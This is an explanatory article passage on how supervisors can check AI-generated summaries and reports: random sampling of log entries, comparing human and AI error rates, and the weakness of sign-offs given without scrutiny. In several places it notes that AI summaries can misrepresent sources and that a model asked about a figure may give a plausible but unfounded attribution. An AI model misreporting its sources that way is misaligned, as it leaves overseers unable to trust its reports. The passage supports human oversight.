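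Supervisors can remedy this by also choosing some log entries or test results at random and checking whether the summary represents them correctly. That still won't reliably find rare events. If one log entry in 1,000 records something serious, a supervisor would need to read about 3,000 random entries for a 95% chance of seeing one. For such events, it makes more sense to define in advance which records a person must always read in full and have ordinary software select them from the original log.

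### Human summaries contain errors too

It would be unfair to hold AI to a standard that people don't meet. Human authors also misquote their sources. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a review of 15 studies that found an error rate of 14.5%. A supervisor who rejected AI summaries because some citations are wrong might end up with human summaries that are no better, or with none.

There is good reason to use AI summaries, but people still need to check them. A supervisor can ask a human analyst where a number came from and often get a useful answer. If the supervisor asks a model, the answer may be just another plausible attribution. AI systems can also write reports much faster than people can check them, so even if they made errors at the same rate as human analysts, more errors would get through.

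Checking part of a report is still worthwhile. If 5% of the claims are wrong, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one error. Checking the claims behind the conclusion also protects the decision that matters most. Good tools can make reviewers more productive. In a 36-paper study in *FactReview* (2026), reviewers given an AI-generated report on each paper's claims found an average of 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 without it, and spent 74% less time. The study counted problems of every kind, so the gain for misattributed claims could be larger or smaller.

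A sign-off that requires no checking doesn't help much. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a literature-review system that stops at several points until a person approves the work. After using it for about 15 minutes, 35% of the 63 participants still reported high trust in unchecked AI summaries. The researchers did not measure how carefully people used the stops, but they warn that approval without scrutiny gives only the appearance of oversight.

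A reviewer can avoid giving that impression by recording what they did, for example: "I checked all 12 claims behind the recommendation and 60 of the other 288, chosen at random, against the cited passages. I found no errors." Whoever relies on the report then knows that up to about 5% of the 288 could still be wrong, and can decide whether that is good enough.
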